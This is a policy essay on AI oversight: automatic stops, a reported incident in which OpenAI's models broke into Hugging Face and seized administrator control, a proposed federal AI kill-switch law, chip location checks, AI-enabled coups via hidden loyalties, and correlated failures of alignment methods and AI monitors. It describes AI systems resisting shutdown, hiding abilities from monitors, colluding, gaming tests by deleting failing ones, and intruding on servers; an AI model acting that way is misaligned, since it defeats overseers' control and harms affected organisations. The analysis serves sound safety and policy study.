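Suppose pausing an AI test costs $10,000 in idle computers and lost work, and a missed intrusion costs $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if at least one alarm in about a thousand is real. An unnecessary stop to a hospital's computer system could injure patients, so the alarm there would need to be far more reliable. Internal AI tests are therefore among the easiest places to use automatic stops. But the calculation doesn't account for staff who keep losing work to false alarms and will want to raise the threshold or switch the system off.

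The comparison with markets is also limited, because exchanges could cancel the worst trades of May 2010 afterwards, whereas nobody can take back stolen data. Hugging Face could replace its passwords to protect itself in future, but it could not delete the models' copies of its source code. A cut-off for AI agents therefore has to take effect earlier than one for share trading to be equally useful.

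### When defenders learn of a flaw first

People can still respond in time if they learn of a weakness before attackers use it. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs many websites, and its developers release a fix before any attack. Detection and most of the diagnosis are then done.

The website owners in this example still have to decide what to do and install the fix. They can gain time for both by limiting access to their sites, a hedging action that doesn't require proof of an attack. Visitors would temporarily lose some service.

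The head start may be short, because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. An owner who waits for a convenient time to install a fix could therefore lose most of the head start.

OpenAI reported flaws in the software its models exploited, and the software's maker released fixes, which may have given other companies that use it such a head start. Hugging Face's staff had no advance warning of the flaws in their systems, and the models already had administrator control by the time staff cut off their access.

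## Shutdown powers and chip tracking that assume a trustworthy overseer

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the federal government order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The power seems useful whatever form the danger takes, but an official could also use it against a harmless model. Congress cannot know which officials it is trusting with this power, because laws usually outlast the officials who first use them.

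### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft posted by Lieu's office, covers companies that offer outside customers an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below California's threshold.

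These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The companies would operate these controls, and the government would have none of its own.

Only the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to use it. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, and all four officials serve under the president. The Secretary "may" order action in proportion to the incident but is not required to.

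Four kinds of incident would permit an order, and a company that learned of one would have 15 days to report it:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
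- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the test of deaths or damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control test is so broad that it might cover a programming assistant that deletes a failing software test to make its work appear to pass. A sensible official would ignore such a case, but one looking for a pretext could use it.

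In another respect, the power is narrower than its publicity suggests. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government considers too dangerous, and the sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the draft, the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, so the Secretary could not act against a model that had shown alarming behavior in tests but done nothing outside them.

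The draft also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an exact repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore not seem to trigger the emergency power. The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI had lost control of its environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead. Another obstacle, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

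In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy tried to rush a similar bill through the Senate in September, but Paul blocked it, objecting to regulating a whole industry in a day without hearing from people in it. The idea may do better next year. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that President Trump said in April that there should be such a safeguard.

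### One incident, three overseers

Suppose dozens of banks use a model to check payments. It starts approving transfers it should block, and losses pass $100 million. The developer fears losing customers and wants to keep the model running while engineers look for the fault.

An overseer who acts well orders the developer to disable the payment function and move the banks to an earlier version. Other customers keep their service, and the order ends once the engineers fix the fault. The draft directs the department to consider such graduated steps and to account for the risk to critical infrastructure.

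This works best against a danger that lasts for weeks, because a company could take 15 days to report it. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates thinks the whole debate is premature, because AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He would prefer compulsory monitoring. The models that broke into Hugging Face did take administrator control of several groups of servers, which weakens his claim that AI systems do not yet seize computers, although people were still able to stop them. Gates is right that monitoring has to come first, because nobody can order the shutdown of something they have not noticed.

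If the Secretary is distracted, unconvinced or friendly with the developer and does nothing, the emergency power goes unused, because nobody else can issue an order under the bill. The developer might still use its own switch, but it will have one only if the department has written the rules that require it. The department also updates the definitions of which companies and systems the law covers. One unwilling official could therefore disable most of the law without repealing it.

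State governments could provide a backup unless Congress stops them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text that would do this.

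The worst case is an overseer who uses the power for personal or partisan ends. For example, the payment fault could be trivial, with an election a week away and the opposition's campaign dependent on the same model. The Secretary could declare a loss of control and order a full shutdown, while a competing model that the governing party uses stays online. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The order remains in force throughout, so the opposition would be without the model until the election was over.

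The developer could also go to a federal appeals court at once, and the court could presumably suspend the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges. After a hearing, defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, which for the smallest company covered is about 15 times what the model earns in a day. This is reversal, because the voters would have been better off without this power. A private threat might achieve the same thing without an order, leaving nothing to appeal or report to Congress.

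The trade-off can be put roughly as

value = *g* × *B* − *a* × *H* − *c*

where *g* is the chance that the overseer uses the power well, *B* is the benefit of doing so, *a* is the chance of abuse, *H* is the harm from abuse and *c* is the cost of maintaining the system. If abuse would do four times as much harm as proper use would prevent, the overseer must be more than four times as likely to use the power well as to abuse it. Nobody can measure these chances for officials who have not yet taken office. But Congress can choose rules that lower *a* or *H*, and then ask how much of *B* they give up.

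The best argument for the bill is that governments will act without it. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, so an official who wants to misuse power over AI already has some means to do so. Lieu wants the government to have a clear authority and process instead, and a law that requires proportionate orders and a report to Congress would be an improvement. However, the draft leaves the older powers in place, so an official could still choose whichever power had the fewest checks.

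### Chips that report their location

Some supporters of export controls want similar oversight of hardware, through chips that report their location or can be disabled remotely. These two features should be judged separately, because an overseer can do much less harm with a chip's location than with the power to disable it.

One way to check a location is to time a message. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

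greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a correct reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. A chip that doesn't reply might be broken, switched off or stolen. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could send false replies from another machine.

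Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet without changing the result of the check. The hardware also cannot determine who may see the location records. The manufacturer, the Commerce Department, an intelligence agency and the host country might all want them, and a complete map of a country's AI chips would be valuable to a saboteur.

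With location records alone, a good overseer can investigate chips that have moved. If the overseer is absent, the records go unread and the safeguard collapses. A corrupt overseer could pursue one company's missing chips and ignore another's, or leak the chips' locations. That would do real damage, but remote disabling has far more potential for reversal because it would let the same person shut down the computers of a foreign hospital or a political opponent.

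The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required export-controlled chips to have a means of location verification within six months of the law taking effect. Exporters would have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone astray or that someone had tampered with it. The bill also called for officials to study further security mechanisms, but it did not require remote disabling. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece that calls the chip bill a kill switch for semiconductors, reports growing support for adding the bill to this year's defence bill.

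Nvidia rejects any compulsory control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in off switch would help hackers, create a single point of failure and give customers a reason to distrust American technology. Reber said the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone is different because the owner controls it. That December, Nvidia described optional software that would let customers monitor their own chips, including their location.

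Nvidia has a large commercial interest in selling chips abroad with few conditions, but its argument against remote disabling is sound. The argument is weaker against location checks, because knowing where a chip is does not let a hacker turn it off. The optional software also suggests that the technical difficulties are manageable. But smugglers will not install optional software, so a voluntary scheme mainly tracks honest customers.

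CyberScoop makes the same objection to Lieu's bill, comparing it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the device the following year. The comparison is less convincing for AI models that run on their developer's own servers, because the developer can already switch them off and a legal duty to keep that ability adds little new vulnerability. Putting an off switch in a chip that somebody else owns would create a new vulnerability.

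The piece is more persuasive about foreign customers, who may not want to depend on systems that the US government can have turned off. European governments have no say in who becomes Secretary of Homeland Security. Even if Americans trust the overseer, foreign customers may reasonably switch to another supplier, which would weaken the controls.

### The wiretap precedent

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authority. A company employee has to take part in activating each interception on the company's premises, so the police cannot start one there on their own.

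In November 2024 the FBI and CISA jointly reported that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had compromised the networks of several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to American law-enforcement requests under court orders.

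The joint statement is weaker evidence against built-in access than many critics assume, because it does not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. It does establish that a foreign state obtained information connected with lawful surveillance, even though the law made police access depend on both courts and company employees. Those safeguards restrain officials who follow the procedure, but they don't stop a hacker who bypasses it.

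The aftermath also shows that oversight can change without a change in the law. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 act obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, under new leadership.

The use of a stolen shutdown power would be easier to detect than the use of stolen call records, which helps the defenders, because people notice at once when a service stops. But the thief could choose when to shut the model down, such as at the start of a cyberattack that the defenders were using it to resist.

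### AI-assisted seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a much graver abuse. It starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and enough of them may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate, which weakens one of the oldest checks on power.

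Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might survive as those models helped build their successors and spread into the army and civil service. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

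An official could use a shutdown power to gain exclusive access to AI without building anything, by turning off the models that courts, journalists and opposition parties use while the government's own models keep running. Lieu's bill would require a separate finding about each company, but the loss-of-control test is loose and there are few companies to cover.

The argument also supports having a shutdown switch, because somebody would need to act quickly if a model with a secret loyalty had spread through a government. But the person with the authority to shut the model down might be the one it secretly serves. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to advanced capabilities, so that several institutions can check one another. Giving one department sole control of the switch fits poorly with that advice.

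This danger may not be close. An AI system can help with planning and hacking long before it can occupy a television station, and a would-be dictator who needs soldiers still has to persuade them. Partial versions are therefore likely to come first, such as a government that uses AI to watch its opponents with a much smaller staff. There is still good reason to set legal limits early, because they are easier to pass before anyone wants to abuse the power.

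### Limits on the power and what they cost in speed

Every check that could stop a bad order might also delay a good one. The times below are rough estimates for an emergency order to an AI company.

| Limit | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of a second, independent official | One person acting alone | Minutes to hours |
| Court approval before the order | Orders without evidence | Hours to days |
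| Court approval soon after the order | A long shutdown on a pretext | None at the start |
| Public log of orders | Secret or selective use | Almost none |
| Automatic expiry | An emergency that never ends | None at the start; work at each renewal |
| Narrow technical scope | Shutting down harmless services | Time to find the faulty part |

Splitting authority protects against abuse only if the people who share it are independent. If two officials each have a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive order and decide independently, the chance that both approve is 1 per cent. If both obey the same president, it stays close to 10 per cent. Requiring the Commerce Secretary's consent would therefore add little protection against a president's abuse. Independent officials would also block more justified orders. If each would approve a justified order 90 per cent of the time, both would approve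 it only 81 per cent of the time.

A judge is more independent, and American surveillance law already has a way to involve one without delaying urgent action. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise foreign-intelligence surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could allow an immediate order that lapses unless a court approves it within, say, three days. The government would then have to justify the order, whereas Lieu's draft leaves the company to challenge it. Judges may still defer to officials who cite secret intelligence, so the court would need technical advisers who can examine the evidence.

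Public logs take little effort to keep, but the draft barely provides for them. It requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline, and it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. The department could publish the company's name, the action and the legal ground within a day, and withhold details of a flaw until engineers had fixed it. The log should also include informal requests to withdraw a model, because otherwise officials will prefer them to formal orders.

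The draft has no expiry dates. A seven-day limit would make officials produce fresh evidence for each renewal, although renewal can become routine. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025 because successive presidents had renewed it. Requiring a judge or Congress to approve each renewal would make it harder for renewals to become routine.

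A narrow shutdown order does less damage if the overseer is wrong or dishonest, but it can miss part of the danger, as OpenAI at first missed one running copy of its research model in July. In a fast-moving incident, it may be safer to stop everything for a few hours and restore the harmless parts as engineers clear them. The law can still limit what officials may do, for example by allowing them to stop a model but forbidding them to alter it, read its users' messages or disable customers' hardware.

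The most promising arrangement lets the overseer issue a shutdown order quickly, but makes the order public and short-lived and puts it before a judge within three days. This would barely slow an honest overseer at the start. A dishonest one would still have three days, which is enough to disrupt an election, so a complete shutdown of a widely used model shortly before a vote might need a judge's approval first. A dangerous system could then run for a few more hours, unless the company shut it down itself.

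## AI safety techniques that fail together

One dishonest official can defeat a shutdown law, and one unclear test can leave a safeguard switched off. The usual remedy is defence in depth, which means using several protections together, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI include it in their approaches to safety. Several protections are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. At Fukushima Daiichi, most of the generators failed for the same reason, since one flood was high enough to disable them.

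### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether different ways of aligning AI systems, or making them reliably pursue what people intend, would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common.
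- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI system does some or all of the rating, using principles that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
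- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the process repeats.

Dung and Mai then judged which of seven conditions could defeat each technique. The table rearranges their ratings.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
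|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to share people's aims | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude against the people using them to check each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
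| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many areas | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

The widest overlap is the last one, which could defeat six of the seven techniques. Four other conditions could each defeat four.

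The three techniques that fit most easily into the way companies already train models also share the most weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and RLHF has all of those except collusion. A developer could readily combine the three as layers of protection, but Dung and Mai don't expect any of them to withstand early deception or a sudden jump in capability.

They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each withstands conditions that could defeat the other. On their ratings, only dangerous behaviour in new situations threatens both. But they knew of no developer that had trained a leading model through debate, and it is an open question whether the two techniques would work together.

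The ratings are Dung and Mai's judgements, based on how each technique works rather than on measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. For example, they concluded that RLHF could fail for very capable models because people cannot reliably rate answers far beyond their own understanding. A condition counts against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, so the same rating could stand for a 2 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance.

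The paper's table and text also conflict on iterated amplification. In the table, the technique is not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems may be prone to both because they can still become superhuman. The published version, Dung and Mai (2026), contains the same conflict. Its discussion of the results matches the text on deception, since it exempts only debate and Scientist AI.

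If the text is right, deception could defeat five of the seven techniques and collusion could defeat four. Iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two. That would undermine Dung and Mai's claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest, because representation engineering has only two. The text also counts extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark.

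### The arithmetic of joint failure

Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

Real protections probably fall somewhere in between. Take three layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they all fail with probability

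0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that each layer fails 2 per cent of the time in nine scenarios out of ten, and 82 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average is still 10 per cent. But even if the layers fail independently within each scenario, the chance that all three fail is

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 per cent

That is 55 times as often, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth scenario. Someone who tested each layer separately would measure a 10 per cent failure rate in both cases, so they could not tell the two cases apart. Even ten such layers would all fail together about 1.4 per cent of the time.

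There is a simple general result for two layers of the same kind. Let θ be the chance that a layer fails in a given scenario. Within that scenario, both layers fail with probability θ². Averaged over all the scenarios, this becomes

joint failure = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both layers fail if their failures are independent. The second measures how much the failure rate varies between scenarios. In the example the second term is 0.0576, so the probability that two layers fail together is 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676, or about 6.8 per cent.

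Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this result for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their θ is the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input, which is unlikely because some inputs are harder than others. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too.

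The result changes if the layers work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. For two methods, A and B,

joint failure = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

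### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

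Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program passed 200 preliminary tests, they ran it on a million random ones and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

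About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so these mistakes did not come from a single teacher or classroom.

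The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial software. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They stressed that using several versions might still be worthwhile, as long as nobody calculates the reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. The new experiment used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the preliminary tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million main tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

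Many of the faulty programs failed on exactly the same tests, even when models from different companies wrote them in different languages. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the company and the language did not help with a problem that many models misunderstood in the same way.

### Shared errors among language models

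Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs.

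Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this overlap. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors. Still, the overlap is large enough that developers should not assume two models from different companies will catch each other's mistakes.

A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

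This matters for safety because developers use AI systems to check other AI systems, as OpenAI's Codex can do before a risky action. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models from their own company or family the most.

A safety monitor that shares blind spots with the model it watches could similarly approve something it should stop. Shared mistakes on exam questions are only weak evidence of this. Noticing that another system is stealing passwords is a different task from stealing them, and a monitor may be good at noticing the theft even if both systems make the same mistakes about law. Developers would need to measure how often the monitor misses the actions that the other safeguards also miss.

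### Policies that need the same warning or regulator

Several policies can share a weakness. Suppose a developer plans four responses to a model that could help people make biological weapons: stricter filters, stronger security for the model's weights, a warning to the government and a delayed release. If all four are triggered by the same test, none of them will happen when that test misses the danger.

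Let *q* be the chance that the test misses the danger, and *p* the chance that each response fails even after a warning. If the responses otherwise fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them fail is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ

With *q* at 10 per cent and *p* at 20 per cent, one response fails 28 per cent of the time. Two fail together 13.6 per cent of the time, three 10.7 per cent and four 10.1 per cent. The figure never falls below 10 per cent, however many responses the developer adds. Once there are three, improving the test would help far more than adding another response.

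Safeguards can also fail together when they depend on one regulator. A government might require testing before release, outside audits, incident reports and a way to shut models down, and put one agency in charge of enforcing them all. If the agency's head opposes regulation or its budget disappears, all four may fail at about the same time.

Having several regulators provides some protection. New York can demand an incident report when the federal government does not, and the European Commission can restrict a model in its own market when no American official acts. A federal law that blocked new state rules, as the original FRONTIER Act would in several areas, would reduce this protection. But California, New York and the EU all rely heavily on what developers find out about their own models, so one misleading company test could affect all three. The Commission's power to evaluate models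 itself is valuable partly because it provides a second source of information.

Different safety techniques can also depend on the same political support. Dung and Mai expect that companies in a race will avoid expensive safety techniques, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be able to afford them. Public funding would protect against commercial pressure but not against a general loss of interest in AI safety, because legislators might cut the projects' funding at the same time as companies cut their own safety work.

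A sudden jump in AI capability could make many policies fail at once, because scheduled tests, new laws and better security could all come too late. Each policy might have an acceptable record in ordinary years, but planners could learn little from those records about how the policies would do together during such a jump.

### When a weaker measure adds more

Evidence supports the view that safety layers still help when their failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took the majority result, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

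Voting also helped in the 2026 experiment, where it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the one-program average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting easily overruled the bad program because the others didn't share most of its errors, but it could not help when two of the three members made the same mistake. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on at least one test.

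In the earlier calculation, using three layers instead of one also nearly halves the overall risk of failure, from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. In the nine ordinary scenarios, the risk falls from 2 per cent to less than one in 100,000. If extra layers are cheap, adding them makes sense even when they share a weakness. However, the third layer lowers the overall risk by only 1.2 percentage points, and the same money might reduce risk more if spent elsewhere.

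A planner choosing a new safety layer should ask how often it would fail when the existing layers have already failed. Its average failure rate can be a poor guide to this. Suppose the first layer fails 2 per cent of the time in the nine ordinary scenarios and 82 per cent of the time in the tenth. The table compares three possible second layers.

| Second layer | Fails in ordinary scenarios | Fails in the tenth | Average | Both layers fail |
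|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the first | 2% | 82% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Weaker but unrelated | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Weaker, but good in the tenth scenario | 40% | 10% | 37% | 1.5% |

The unrelated layer fails three times as often as a copy of the first layer, but it leaves less than half the risk. It would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached about 68 per cent. The last layer has the highest average failure rate of the three but leaves the least risk, because it works in the cases where the first layer usually fails. This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

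The same reasoning applies to responses that depend on one biological test. Two such responses fail together 13.6 per cent of the time. Adding a third that needs the same test would reduce this to 10.7 per cent, while adding a measure that works without the test would reduce it to 6.8 per cent, even if that measure failed half the time. Restrictions on dangerous biological materials might be one such measure, since they can hinder an attacker even if nobody has noticed that a model is dangerous. But a government has to enforce them, so they would be a poor backup for other measures that rely on the same officials.

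A weaker measure has this advantage only if the existing layers share a weakness. If the first layer failed 10 per cent of the time in every scenario, adding an independent layer with the same failure rate would reduce joint failure to 1 per cent, whereas adding one that failed 30 per cent of the time would reduce it only to 3 per cent. The planner also has to know something about the bad scenario, but rare events provide little data, and it is easy to assume that two measures are different because different organisations run them.

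Varied safeguards also stop more harmless activity when any one of them can block a model or stop a system. If three independent safeguards each stop harmless activity 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them will do so about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³).

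## When a failed measure is useless and when it does harm

Adding a safeguard that might fail makes sense if a failure wastes only the money spent on it, but some failed safeguards do harm. Britain's influenza strategy was mostly useless against COVID-19, but a power to shut down AI systems could help a dishonest official win an election, which would be worse than having no such power.

### The value of a measure that might fail

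Let *p* be the chance that a measure's assumption holds, *V* the measure's value if it does, *F* its value if it does not, and *c* its cost. Both *V* and *F* compare the outcome with what would have happened without the measure. Then

expected value = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *c*

Suppose *p* = 0.5, *V* = 10 and *c* = 1. If the measure collapses when the assumption fails, *F* = 0 and the expected value is

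0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

so the measure is still worth having. If it reverses, with *F* = −12, the expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) − 1 = −2

and people would be better off without it. The break-even point is *F* = −8.

The same formula shows how much people need to agree about the future to support the same measure. The collapsing measure is worth adopting if the assumption has more than a 10 per cent chance of holding, so someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent can both support it. The reversing measure needs a chance of at least 59 per cent, so those two people would disagree about it.

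A measure that collapses when its assumption fails can have a positive expected value and still be the wrong choice. Suppose the same money would buy a duller measure worth 6 whether or not the assumption holds. After its cost, the duller measure is worth 5, compared with 4 for the collapsing one. A planner who can afford both may want both, but political effort is harder to spread across several measures than money is. A legislature that has time for only one AI law this year gives up the alternatives, even if the law it passes does no harm.

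### The cases compared

The table classifies the earlier cases by what happened when the assumption failed, or what would happen if it did. Some cases have two rows because the outcome differed between their parts.

| Measure | Assumption that fails | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy | The disease is influenza | Collapse | The government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. |
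| American outbreak laboratories | Institutions let people use them | Partial collapse | Official rules delayed the use of equipment that the country already had. |
| Generators for Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 to 5 | The sea stays below the design height | Collapse | One flood left all five units without generator power. |
| Unit 6's air-cooled generator | The sea stays below the design height | Holding | It stood on higher ground and kept running. |
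| Anthropic's 2023 testing schedule | Progress is gradual | Partial collapse | A jump could leave a dangerous model poorly protected during training, but tests before release would still help. |
| Biological-weapon thresholds | Tests give clear signals | Partial collapse | The tests were ambiguous, but Anthropic switched on its filters as a precaution. |
| Chip export controls | Few suppliers matter | Partial collapse | They preserve a large gap in total computing power but cannot prevent every dangerous training run. |
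| Compute thresholds | Few developers can train a dangerous model | Partial collapse | They still cover the largest training runs but miss capabilities that have become cheap. |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Competitors and governments act too | Partial collapse | The promise lost its value, but the filters and published frameworks survived. |
| Human response to the Hugging Face intrusion | People have time to act | Partial collapse | Staff cut off the models only after they had taken data and gained administrator control. |
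| Hugging Face's limit on database access | People have time to act | Holding | It blocked the models without anyone having to react. |
| Federal shutdown power | The overseer is trustworthy | Reversal | A dishonest official could shut down services that opponents rely on. |
| Chip location records | The overseer is trustworthy | Collapse or reversal | An inactive overseer would ignore them, while a corrupt one could leak them to a saboteur. |
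| Several alignment techniques together | They fail for different reasons | Partial collapse | They still help in ordinary conditions, but one shared weakness could defeat most of them. |

Partial collapse is the commonest result because most of these measures combine parts that rely on different assumptions.

Britain's strategy could be classed as either a collapse or a reversal. If its reputation reassured ministers so much that they never asked about testing and tracing, it did harm and was a reversal. But that depends on what the government would have done without the strategy. Collapse seems the safer label, because there is little reason to think that a government with no pandemic strategy would have built a testing system.

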